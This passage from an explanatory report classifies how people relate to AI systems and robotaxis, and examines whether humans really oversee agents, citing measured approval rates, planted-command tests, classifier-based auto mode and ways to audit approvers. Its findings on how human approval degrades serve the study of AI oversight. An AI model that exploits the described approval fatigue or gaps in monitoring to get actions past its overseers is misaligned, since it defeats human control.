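The rule is limited to what happens when the system succeeds. If the robotaxi scrapes the delivery van, it hinders the van driver's goals by failing, which belongs in a safety assessment. A system with an excellent safety record can still hinder many people by working as its designers intended.

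### Applying the rule to the invented case

The table covers everyone in the two invented examples, including the van driver and the depot staff whom the original list left out. The responses are also invented.

| Person | Goal | Effect | Response | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Get the date fault repaired | Helps | The agent works on the engineer's instruction | Assistance |
| Administrator | Keep the agent out of unsuitable projects | Can hinder | The agent waits for approval, and he answers promptly | Cooperation |
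| Model's developer | Earn money from the model | Helps | Nobody acts on this particular repair | Incidental benefit |
| Volunteer maintainer | Have a library that works | Helps | She explains what to change, and the agent revises the code | Cooperation |
| Volunteer maintainer | Keep her evening free | Hinders | She gives up an hour to check the change | Accommodation |
| Junior programmer | Learn by making repairs | Hinders | Nobody acts on it | Unanswered hindrance |
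| Rider | Reach the destination | Helps | The robotaxi drives there on request | Assistance |
| Remote assistant | Resolve requests safely | Helps | The car proposes a path, and the assistant checks it | Cooperation |
| Driver in the next lane | Keep moving | Hinders | The car signals and waits for a gap, and the driver makes one | Cooperation |
| Taxi driver | Earn the fare | Hinders | The robotaxi company cuts its prices to win riders | Competition |
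| Van driver | Finish the delivery | Leaves alone | None | No relation |
| Depot staff | Have paid work | Helps | Nobody acts on this particular trip | Incidental benefit |

The maintainer needs two rows because the same pull request helps one of her goals and hinders another. Using only "cooperation" would suggest that she had no reason to complain, while using only "accommodation" would suggest that she gained nothing.

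The classifications can change when people change their behaviour, even if the system stays the same. If the junior programmer started taking the easy faults each morning before anyone could give them to the agent, the two would be competing. If a senior colleague set aside some repairs for the junior to practise on, the company's side would be accommodating the junior. The driver in the next lane could move from cooperation to competition within seconds by accelerating to close the gap.

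Nobody in the table is in a confrontation. If the maintainer banned changes written by agents and the company submitted them anyway under an employee's name, the two would be in a confrontation, even if the agent wrote the same code as before.

Some entries depend on how the classifier words the goal. For example, if the junior programmer's goal is worded as "have a library that works", the agent helps. The safest approach is to ask people what they are trying to do. If that is impossible, the classifier should record the assumed goal so others can dispute it.

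### Checking that two raters agree

A classification is of little use if two careful people apply the same rule and get different answers. To check whether this happens, two raters can classify the same cases without consulting each other. In a hypothetical example, they read descriptions of 100 cases, each with one person, one system and one goal, and assign each case to one of four categories.

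| Rater A ↓ / Rater B → | Assistance | Cooperation | Competition | Confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | 18 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 7 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Competition | 0 | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Confrontation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The raters agreed on the 70 cases along the diagonal, so their observed agreement is 0.70. But they would have agreed on some cases even by guessing. Each rater used each category for 25 of the 100 cases, so the probability that both would choose assistance by chance is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. The probability is the same for each of the other three categories, so the total chance agreement is 0.25.

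Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Here the raters' agreement was 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

The table is more useful than the single number for improving the rule. Of the 30 disagreements, 26 are between assistance and cooperation or between competition and confrontation. If the researchers merged each pair into one category, the raters would agree on 96 cases, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.92. The raters can easily tell whether a relation is helpful or adverse, but they need a clearer definition of when help becomes mutual and when competition becomes a dispute.

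Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose both raters labelled 80% of the cases assistance, 10% cooperation and 5% each of the others. Chance agreement would rise to 0.655, and with the same observed agreement of 0.70, kappa would be only 0.13. A company that tested the rule mainly on satisfied customers could therefore report 70% agreement even though its raters agreed little more often than they would by chance.

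Readers also need to check what a published kappa refers to. Shi and colleagues report 0.79 for three raters, using a related measure called Fleiss' kappa, and describe this as substantial agreement. That figure measures agreement on which papers were eligible for the survey, not on whether a particular system was assistive or collaborative.

Raters can agree on a classification and still be wrong. For example, two raters could both assume that a maintainer welcomes help when she would rather make the repairs herself. Raters working from written descriptions therefore also need to check their classifications against what the people involved say.

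### Rating categories that occur together

Cohen's kappa requires each rater to put each case in exactly one category, which causes trouble if the case is simply "the maintainer and the coding agent". A rater thinking about the maintainer's library might choose cooperation, while one thinking about her evening might choose accommodation. Both would be right, but kappa would count them as disagreeing. Splitting the case by goal, as in the table for the invented case, solves much of this problem.

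Researchers may still want to rate whole pairs, for example to find out how often assistance and competition occur together. In that case, they can ask a yes-or-no question about each category and calculate a separate kappa for each question.

Suppose two raters look for competition and confrontation in 100 pairs:

| | Competition | Confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 24 | 1 |
| Only rater A says yes | 6 | 3 |
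| Only rater B says yes | 6 | 3 |
| Both say no | 64 | 93 |
| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The raters agreed more often about confrontation, but only because it was rare and both usually said no. Of the seven pairs in which at least one rater saw a confrontation, they agreed on one. An average across the categories would hide this. Researchers would need to collect more confrontations, such as disputes over deleted comments, to find out whether raters can recognise them reliably.

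## Tool, assistant, teammate, companion: classifying by social relation

Two raters can agree from a written description that the coding agent assists the engineer, but they can't determine from it whether the engineer thinks of the agent as software or as something like a junior colleague. People commonly use four words for these relationships. A person uses a tool and owes it nothing. An assistant takes instructions and does part of the work. A teammate shares a goal and some of the responsibility for reaching it. A companion is there for its company, whether or not it does any work.

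"Tool", "assistant", "teammate" and "companion" can each refer to what a company calls its product, how people behave towards it, or what they believe about it. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that behaviour and belief often differ.

### Are people polite to computers?

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University summarised years of experiments in *The Media Equation* (1996). They concluded that people respond to computers and televisions the same way they respond to other people. This idea, which became known as "computers are social actors", holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines, even while denying that a machine deserves such treatment.

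People tend to be kinder when they tell someone how well that person did than when they tell a third party. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people treat computers the same way. Thirty people did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance, either on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more highly, and their ratings varied less. A second study of 30 people found the same with computers that spoke.

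The identical computer helps rule out the possibility that participants were simply more generous when typing than when writing by hand, because ratings would then have been higher on both computers. However, each of the three groups had only about ten people.

Later attempts to reproduce these effects have had mixed results. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, which failed. In that 2020 study, Leichtmann and Nitsch had 107 people talk briefly with a robot and then rate it, giving their answers to the same robot, to a different robot or on a tablet. The data did not support the prediction that people would give kinder ratings when answering to the robot they had just met.

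In 2023, Heyselaar repeated an early experiment on social responses with desktop computers and did not find the effect. According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), Heyselaar concluded that the theory "no longer applies to desktop computers". The same paper suggests that users have become harder to impress as they have learned more about technology. On this view, a name, a picture or a personality might prompt social behaviour, though a plain text box no longer does.

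The failed robot study does not fit this explanation well, because a talking robot has more human features than a desktop computer. People may instead have become used to such features. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports no social response to computers among people aged 18 to 29, but finds one among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. It attributes the difference between age groups to familiarity, although there could be other causes. If the finding holds, two people could use the same program in the same role but have different social relations with it.

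*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) still treats the basic idea as valid, with desktop computers as a possible exception. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules and kept no record of the user. An agent that has stored months of someone's preferences is very different from such a machine, so neither the original findings nor the failed replications settle how people treat it.

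### A self-driving car called Iris

Vehicle research has tested whether social features change how much people trust a machine. Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator:

- a normal car that they drove themselves
- a self-driving car that could control its steering and speed, with an experimenter explaining its features
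- the same self-driving car with the name Iris, a female gender and a recorded human voice that gave the explanations.

Everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each. On the second, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had programmed the crash to be almost unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. They measured trust with a questionnaire and from people's reactions to the crash, assuming that someone who trusts a car stays calmer. Sensors recorded each person's heart rate, and students rated from videos how startled each person looked.

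The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| Comparison | Trust that people reported | Trust inferred from reactions | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed self-driving car against normal car | 0.98 higher | No significant difference | 0.93 higher |
| Iris against unnamed self-driving car | No significant difference | 0.68 higher | 0.48 higher |

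The name, gender and voice therefore made people calmer in a crash without clearly changing how much trust they reported. This resembles the politeness experiments, in which people behaved socially but denied doing so. A researcher who only interviewed Iris's passengers could have missed the effect.

Waytz and colleagues explain the result by saying that people attributed a humanlike mind to Iris, but their evidence for this is weaker. They asked participants how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Someone could rate excellent software highly on all four without believing that it had a mind. The voice also meant that the car explained its own actions, which may make a car seem more competent whatever its name is.

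Both self-driving cars had the same driving features, so those features don't explain the additional trust in Iris. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that a General Motors grant supported the research and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would be willing to hand over control.

The social features also affected blame. Participants blamed the unnamed self-driving car more than the normal car, but they blamed Iris 0.44 standard deviations less than the unnamed one. The measure included blame for the car's engineers and manufacturer, so these features may also protect the company. However, the experiment tested only a crash caused by another driver, and participants might have been less lenient if Iris had caused it.

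### Horse and rider

A vehicle can also have a social relation with its driver without speaking. In the early 2000s, Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed the relation between a horse and its rider as a model for sharing control of a vehicle, and the design researcher Donald Norman later brought the idea to a wider audience. With loose reins, the rider lets the horse find its way. When the path becomes difficult or the rider wants to go somewhere else, they tighten the reins and direct the horse more closely. The horse and rider can feel what each other is doing the whole time.

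In a car, the steering wheel could serve as the reins. A light grip would leave most of the steering to the automation, while a firm grip would give the driver more control. The driver would feel the automation's intended movement through the wheel before the car had gone far. In the earlier example, the system could treat a firm grip as a sign that the driver meant to move over to give the cyclist more room.

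The model fits a coding agent less well because an engineer in a meeting has no continuous contact with the agent and cannot sense it heading towards the wrong file. The closest equivalent to the reins is a setting that determines which actions need approval, but the engineer can't tell from the setting when to tighten it.

Unlike a car, a horse also has its own reasons not to fall into a ditch. This difference is central to the dispute over whether a machine can be a teammate.

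### What makes a teammate?

Many researchers describe people and machines as teams or partners without explaining what they mean. Those who do set conditions usually require that both sides share a goal, intend to act towards it, and know what the other is doing. Engineers try to meet the last condition by giving a robot a model of its human partner's knowledge, intentions and skills, which it uses to plan its actions.

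People can feel that they are part of a team on much less than this. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, gave 56 students a problem about surviving in a desert. Each student ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight, a mirror and a quart of water, then exchanged information about them with a computer and ranked them again. The experiment varied two things independently:

- **Label:** half the students belonged to the "blue team" with the "blue computer", while the others were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer".
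- **Shared evaluation:** half would receive the same evaluation as the computer, while the researchers would evaluate the others only on their own work.

The team label had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured, but shared evaluation affected every measure. Students who expected the same evaluation as the computer felt more like part of a team, saw the computer as more like themselves, found its information better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its rankings.

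These students' greater confidence had no basis in the computer's performance. The computer gave everyone the same information and produced its rankings by applying a fixed rule to the student's own, for example by moving the student's second item to fifth place. Nass and colleagues thought designers could encourage team feeling by emphasising how much users depend on a computer. But their result also shows that team feeling is poor evidence that a machine is contributing what a good teammate would.

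Critics of calling a machine a "teammate" say that it only resembles one. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together have a joint commitment, which gives each of them standing to rebuke another who abandons it. If two people agree to walk together and one strides off, the other is entitled to object. When a coding agent stops halfway through a repair, the engineer may complain to the developer, but the agent has not broken a commitment.

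The critics also point out that a machine has nothing at stake. The students and the computer were supposedly evaluated together, but only the students could be pleased or embarrassed by the result. Some philosophers add that partners must, at least some of the time, treat each other as having value beyond their usefulness. Partners don't have to be adults who can reason about morality, since people can also partner with children and working animals. A farm horse's life can go well or badly for it, but nobody has shown that this is true of a coding agent.

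Others reply that what matters is how the machine appears to the person working with it. A designer could also argue that the practical conditions are enough. Someone planning the robotaxi's control room needs to know what information the car and the remote assistant must exchange, which doesn't depend on whether the car can make a commitment.

"Teammate" is therefore a reasonable description of how work is organised. It is a bad basis for deciding who answers for a mistake, because an agent, unlike a human teammate, cannot answer for its share. A company that calls an agent a teammate should specify which person answers for the agent's share.

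### Care, exchange and hierarchy

People expect different behaviour from a friend, a tutor and an employee. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to these expectations when an AI takes one of the roles. It divides the expectations into four kinds: care, transaction (exchange), hierarchy and mating.

The same kind of behaviour can be required in one relationship and forbidden in another. Close friends should care for each other, but it would seem cold for them to keep a precise record of favours. A boss and an employee have a relationship of exchange and hierarchy, in which a sexual advance is unacceptable. People harshly judge a parent who doesn't feed a hungry child, but may not blame a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay.

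Earp et al. give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply would seem like a serious fault in a wellness app that screens people for mental health problems, but it could be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. Someone evaluating the reply therefore needs to know the chatbot's role as well as its words.

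The table summarises how they think the four expectations change.

| Expectation | Between people | When one side is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Each responds to the other's needs without expecting repayment | The AI can respond at any hour without tiring, but not out of concern for the user |
| Exchange | Each gives and receives comparable benefits | The AI gains nothing, so the real exchange is between the user and the provider |
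| Hierarchy | One has authority over the other and should use it well | The AI may know more, but probably cannot take moral responsibility for giving or refusing orders |
| Mating | People find and keep sexual partners, and may have children | The AI can simulate attraction, but cannot feel it or have children |

Hierarchical relationships between people carry over to AI most easily when the human is in charge. Users can give an AI assistant orders much as they would a human assistant. But a good human assistant sometimes refuses an unethical order and takes responsibility for refusing. Developers can program an AI to reject such orders, but on this account the responsibility remains with people.

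Care is harder to transfer to an AI. An AI companion may comfort someone at three in the morning every night, which few friends could do. But human attention is valuable partly because it is limited, and a friend who gives up an evening shows that the other person matters. Designers of AI companions also have to decide how often to remind users that the system doesn't really care. Frequent reminders may disappoint users, but without them, users may trust the system too much and reveal more than they otherwise would.

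The company behind the system complicates all four expectations. Earp and colleagues compare the company to parents who hire a nanny. The nanny has a relation of care with the child and one of exchange with the parents. Parents who can no longer afford the nanny still care how the child will cope. An AI provider has no comparable reason to protect a user from the loss of a companion unless doing so is good for business.

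Replika, a companion chatbot, stopped responding to sexual advances after an update, and some users reported that the change had harmed them. The company had in effect changed the relationship from one of care and mating to one of care alone. Users who run a model on their own computers have more protection, because no provider can change it without their consent.

Earp and colleagues' framework describes what people expect but doesn't establish that those expectations are right. Their evidence that the expectations predict moral judgements comes from a US sample and concerns relationships between people. Expectations also vary between cultures and over time. Doctors, for example, once had more authority over patients than many people would now accept. Some expectations of AI may also change as people get used to it.

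Research on how people describe their relation with AI agents has only just begun. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) examines people who write with an artificial agent, including what happens when the agent doesn't meet their social expectations. It notes that some users treat chatbots as friends or romantic partners. However, people choose companion apps for company, so the way they describe their relation with the app may not apply to people who use an agent to repair software.

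### Does anyone owe the system anything?

Care and exchange are normally mutual, so if an AI really were a friend, its user would have duties to it, which nobody has to a tool. Some people already behave as if they had such duties, for example by comforting an AI companion whose messages express sadness. After the Replika update, some users claimed that the company had harmed both them and their companions.

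Earp and colleagues distinguish what an AI is from what its users believe or pretend it is, and their framework addresses users' beliefs and behaviour. They assume that present and near-future systems have no conscious experience. If so, an AI companion may need electricity to keep running, but it has no well-being that a user could improve or damage. Comforting it may still affect the user, for better or worse.

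They present this as an assumption because researchers still debate whether an advanced AI could become conscious. If it could, the table's claim that an AI gains nothing from an exchange might be wrong. The provider would still have power over the relationship, and that power would matter more because an update could harm the system as well as its user. Calling a product a "friend" has no effect on whether it can feel anything.

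### Classifying the invented case

The engineer probably regards the coding agent as an assistant. Their relation is hierarchical because the engineer gives the orders, while the exchange is between the accounting company and the model's developer. If the engineer types "please" and "thanks", this shows social habits carry over to the agent, but not that the engineer considers it a colleague.

How the maintainer relates to the author of a pull request depends on whether she thinks a person or an agent wrote it. Suppose the pull request is friendly and thanks her for her work. If she believes a newcomer wrote it, she may spend half an hour kindly explaining a fault, because volunteers often help beginners who may contribute later. If she knows an agent wrote it, she may just reject it. The company should therefore identify the agent clearly, so that she can decide how much of her evening to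 spend on the pull request.

The junior programmer's company may call the agent a "teammate". The agent shares the team's goal of working software, but it doesn't teach the junior or give up an interesting repair so that the junior can practise, both of which a senior colleague would have to do.

The rider is a customer of the robotaxi company, even if the car has a name and chats about the weather. The car is the remote assistant's teammate only in the practical sense that they exchange information to get past the van. The driver in the next lane may treat the robotaxi as another driver and wave it through, a social response that the robotaxi may not recognise.

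## Whether users behave as their category assumes

Many categories assign the user a duty. A Level 2 driver must watch the road, and a person who approves an agent's actions must consider each one first. If the user neglects this duty, the category may still describe the product's design correctly, but anyone who uses it to judge safety is relying on a check that nobody makes. People can neglect a duty they understand, so asking users what they know doesn't establish whether they perform it.

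### What drivers think a level asks of them

In July 2018, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues surveyed 292 car owners for *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*. Some participants read SAE International's names for the six levels, with definitions based on the standard, while others read names and definitions the researchers wrote for consumers. For each level, participants ticked which of four tasks they would perform themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, and responding in an emergency. They scored a point for each task they correctly ticked or left blank.

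The average score was 2.77 out of 4, but someone who ticked boxes at random would average 2. The table gives the scores for the consumer names that the researchers compared with the standard's names.

| Name | What the technology does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention Technology | Steps in for a moment, for example to brake | 3.05 |
| Assisted Driving | Shares the driving with the person | 3.52 |
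| Supervised Driving | Drives, but needs a person to supervise | About 2.6 |
| Self-Driving Test Vehicle | Drives while a professional supervises the test | About 2.5 |
| Conditional Self-Driving | Drives by itself in limited conditions | 1.62 |
| Driverless | Drives by itself for the whole trip | 3.06 |

The lowest score may partly reflect the question's wording, which did not specify whether the car was within the limited conditions its automation can handle. A participant who imagined driving to the freeway first would have had good reason to tick "steer". The scoring also deducts one point for each mistake, whether harmless or dangerous. A driver who wrongly expects not to monitor the road could kill someone, while one who wrongly expects to steer a supervised car loses some convenience.

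Simpler wording did not help much. Participants understood the consumer wording better than the standard's for two of the six types and worse for another two, with no clear difference for the rest. The name alone may affect understanding. People scored 3.06 when the researchers called the last type "Driverless" and 2.43 when they called it "Autonomous Driving" with the same definition, although different people answered for each name. The participants' average age was about 62, so the results may not apply to younger buyers.

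People were best at recognising the two ends of the scale. The researchers therefore proposed replacing the six levels with two words, "driving" and "riding", but the survey did not test whether consumers understand this division. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) uses "driving" for technology designed on the expectation that a driver will be in the driver's seat. By that wording, a Level 3 car would count as "driving" even while the person in the seat is allowed to read. This classification is cautious, but a Level 3 owner would still need to learn when they may look away.

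Streetsblog (2021) reported a later survey by the research company J.D. Power, with an MIT co-author, in which only 37% of drivers accurately understood what an autonomous car is. Complacency persisted even after people learned more about the technology or bought a car that had it. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues examine the more basic question of whether drivers know that their car has features such as adaptive cruise control.

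Specialists also make mistakes about the levels. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) first describes a Level 4 car as driving without supervision "under all conditions", which does not fit the standard, and then correctly describes it as doing so "in proper settings".

Many owners who regularly use partial automation are comfortable treating their car as self-driving, even though they are required to supervise it. In a 2022 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of about 600 regular users, this was true of 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems required the driver to supervise. The large differences suggest that a product's design and marketing affect how people understand this duty, though different products may also attract different drivers.

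### Attention and takeover in cars

A level of automation shows which driving tasks a person gives up, but automation also creates new ones. Seppelt and colleagues list both. Someone driving without automation has five tasks: controlling speed, steering, monitoring the environment, monitoring the vehicle and responding in an emergency. At Level 2, the driver has six tasks, because they give up steering and controlling speed but have to monitor the automation, respond to its messages and decide whether conditions are suitable for it.

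They also doubt that drivers who stop steering can monitor the road as well as before. Drivers normally watch the road partly because they need to steer, and they feel the result of steering at once. Without this feedback, they become less engaged and respond worse in an emergency. The researchers suggest having drivers contribute to the steering, as in the horse-and-rider model, or giving them continuous information about what the car is doing. If they are right, telling drivers to pay attention will not fully solve the problem, because steering was part of what kept them attentive.

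Research on other automated work supports the same conclusion. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned, but they performed worse and were less aware of the situation when it failed. These losses were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. Not all the experiments involved driving, so the size of the effect in cars could differ. Still, good performance while the system functions does not show that a person is ready to take over when it fails.

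In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experiments ranged from less than one second to nearly 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. They were quicker if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, or if the car alerted them with sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal.

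At 100 km/h, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds. A designer who allowed only the average time would leave many drivers too little. The measured time also ends when the driver first acts, for example by braking, which may be before they understand the traffic around them. These results show that a Level 3 driver's readiness to perform the fallback depends on the warning, the time available and what they were doing beforehand, none of which the level records. They do not show that the driver cannot perform it.

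### How people approve an agent's actions

Users of agents often have less information to act on than drivers do. A Level 3 car gives a distinct signal when the driver must take over, while an agent may bury a request for help in a page of text or carry on with a mistaken plan. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants misunderstood when to take over, and Lassiter and Bent report that the participants were also unsure what to put in a prompt. Someone this unsure about an agent cannot approve its actions well, however attentive they are, because they do not know what a reasonable action would look like.

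Some products also make it hard for users to intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found five that users cannot easily stop or redirect once the agent has started on a request. Users of those five would struggle to supervise them even if told to.

The best evidence on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked users by default to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic suspects that many were clicking without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since most of the commands were probably safe and a careful user would have approved them too. Users did reject 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they look more closely at a whole plan than at one command among hundreds.

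Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research company, who did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also tested "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. It stopped 89% of the same commands.

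People protecting their own files may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team accounts. But the testers' poor results are hard to dismiss, because the commands were meant to be obvious and even the people who saw one early in a session usually approved it.

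Experts also defer to agents on questions that need judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, the expected rate would be about 50%. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong. However, a company that employs an expert as a "consultant" to an agent presumably wants an independent opinion, and these analysts mostly followed the agent.

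### From approving to supervising

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code as they gain experience. Experienced users behave in a way that at first seems contradictory. A "turn" here is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | More than 40% (by 750 sessions) |
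| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that these users have changed how they oversee the agent. New users check every action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Koopman's terms, the user has gone from decider to supervisor. If so, a fall in manual approvals does not show that people have stopped paying attention, and requiring approval of every action could force them back to a less effective method.

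*SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with coding agents, provides independent evidence that users remain active. It finds that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of the time but asked for corrections after roughly 46% of prompts. Even users who left all the coding to the agent often objected to the result. Much of their oversight therefore happens after the agent has finished. This may be good enough for a file on the user's own computer, which they can change back. In the invented case, the engineer would be too late, because the maintainer would already have the pull request.

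The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of supervision than it appears. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but with automatic approval they have to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if users objected no more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are likely to differ from those who try the product and leave.

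An interruption does not always mean that the user has noticed a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% occurred because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A user who stops the agent because it is slow is present but may not have read anything it wrote.

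It is therefore plausible that experienced users are supervising the agent, and the figures are evidence against the idea that they leave it unattended. But the figures do not measure how many dangerous actions these users catch. The experiment with planted commands did not measure this either, because its participants approved actions one at a time. To find out, researchers would need to plant a dangerous action in a session with automatic approval and record whether the user stops it in time.

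Even if experienced users supervise well, others may not. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before they release it, while in some fields checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. In separate research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that experts in the subject of the work recovered from errors more easily, and that this expertise mattered more than coding skill. An accountant in her first week with an agent might therefore supervise its tax calculations better than a programmer who has used it for a year.

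Human involvement also varies with the difficulty of the task. On Anthropic's platform for outside developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both numbers are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. People seem to be least involved where mistakes are hardest to foresee, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

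### What the label "approver" conceals

Suppose an agent sends its user 1,000 approval requests, of which 2 are harmful. The user notices and rejects half of the harmful requests they examine, and approves everything else.

A user who examines every request will catch 2 × 0.5 = 1 harmful request on average and let the other through. If they instead examine one in ten at random and approve the rest unread, the 100 they examine will contain 0.2 harmful requests on average. They will catch 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and let the other 1.9 through. At that rate, they would catch about one harmful request in every 10,000 they receive.

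The user who examines every request has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of letting both harmful requests through. The user who examines one in ten has a 95% chance of letting each harmful request through, and so about a 90% chance of letting both through. On Feng and colleagues' scale, both users are approvers and both agents are Level 4.

This comparison is unfair to the second user in one respect, because people examine 1,000 requests less carefully than 100. At 20 seconds each, the full set takes more than five and a half hours. If the first user's attention falls until they notice only 5% of harmful requests, as the testers did after 50 or more, they will also catch 0.1 on average, despite spending ten times as long as the second user.

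A better way to save time is to choose which requests to examine. Suppose a filter selects 100 requests and includes 90% of the harmful ones. If the user again notices half of the harmful requests they examine, they will catch 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average, almost as many as by examining all 1,000 with full attention.

| How the user approves | Requests examined | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests let through | Share approved |
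|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines all, notices half | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99.90% |
| Examines one in ten at random, notices half | 100 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 99.99% |
| Examines all, notices 5% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 99.99% |
| Examines 100 chosen by a filter, notices half | 100 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 99.91% |

A company cannot judge its approvers by how often they approve. In the last column, the approval rates of the best and worst users differ by less than one request in a thousand. Even a perfect approver, who caught both harmful requests, would approve 99.8% of all requests.

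The filter also creates a risk that the averages don't show. If the filter always misses the same kind of harmful request, the user will never see one and cannot learn to recognise it. The company should therefore add a few randomly chosen requests to those the filter selects, and check what the filter missed.

### Checking whether people perform the duty

A company can check a category in four steps before relying on it. The example here is the accounting company's administrator, who has to approve the coding agent's first contact with each outside project.

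1. **State the duty as something a person does.** "Oversees the agent" is too vague to test. "Reads the project's rules before each first contact, and refuses if they forbid changes written by agents" is specific enough for two observers to agree on whether he did it.

2. **Check that he can do it.** The request has to name the project, link to its rules and explain what the agent will do. The agent has to wait for his answer, and he needs enough time. If any of this is missing, the company should fix the product before testing the person.

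3. **Measure whether he does it.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject a proposal, and how good a sample of their reviews is. A two-second approval of a page of rules is a strong sign that nobody read it. It also recommends planting faulty proposals and blocking them before they can do harm, as Anthropic's experiment did. This is necessary because real harmful requests may be too rare to measure. The company should spread planted requests over several weeks, including busy days, and use enough of them. If the administrator catches 10 out of 20, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

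4. **Redesign the work or change the category.** The company should decide in advance what result is good enough. If the administrator falls short, it could send him fewer requests, combine them into plans, or have a filter block obvious violations. It then has to repeat the test, because a new screen may only give him a new button to click without reading.

For duties that involve taking over, the company has to measure different things. *Agent Reliability Profiles* distinguishes the time until a person acknowledges a request from the time until they have competent control. It also recommends recording whether the system asked at the right moment, what information it passed on and what it did while it waited. The same distinction would be useful for a robotaxi company's remote staff, because an employee might answer within three seconds but need another minute to understand the scene before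 being ready to take over.

A company can change a user's category to match what the user actually does. If a user approves everything as a formality, *Agent Reliability Profiles* treats the agent as more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate. Feng and colleagues define the level of autonomy by the agent's design, so under their definition it would stay the same. A company can record both the intended and actual roles, for example "designed for an approver; in practice, an observer", but it should choose its other safeguards to suit the actual role.

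Suppose the administrator catches 19 of 20 planted requests when he receives five requests a day, but only 6 of 20 when he receives a hundred. The company can describe him as an approver at five requests a day. At a hundred, it should either hire a second person or treat the agent as if nobody approves its contacts and limit it to projects that have agreed to accept its work.

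## People affected without having chosen the system

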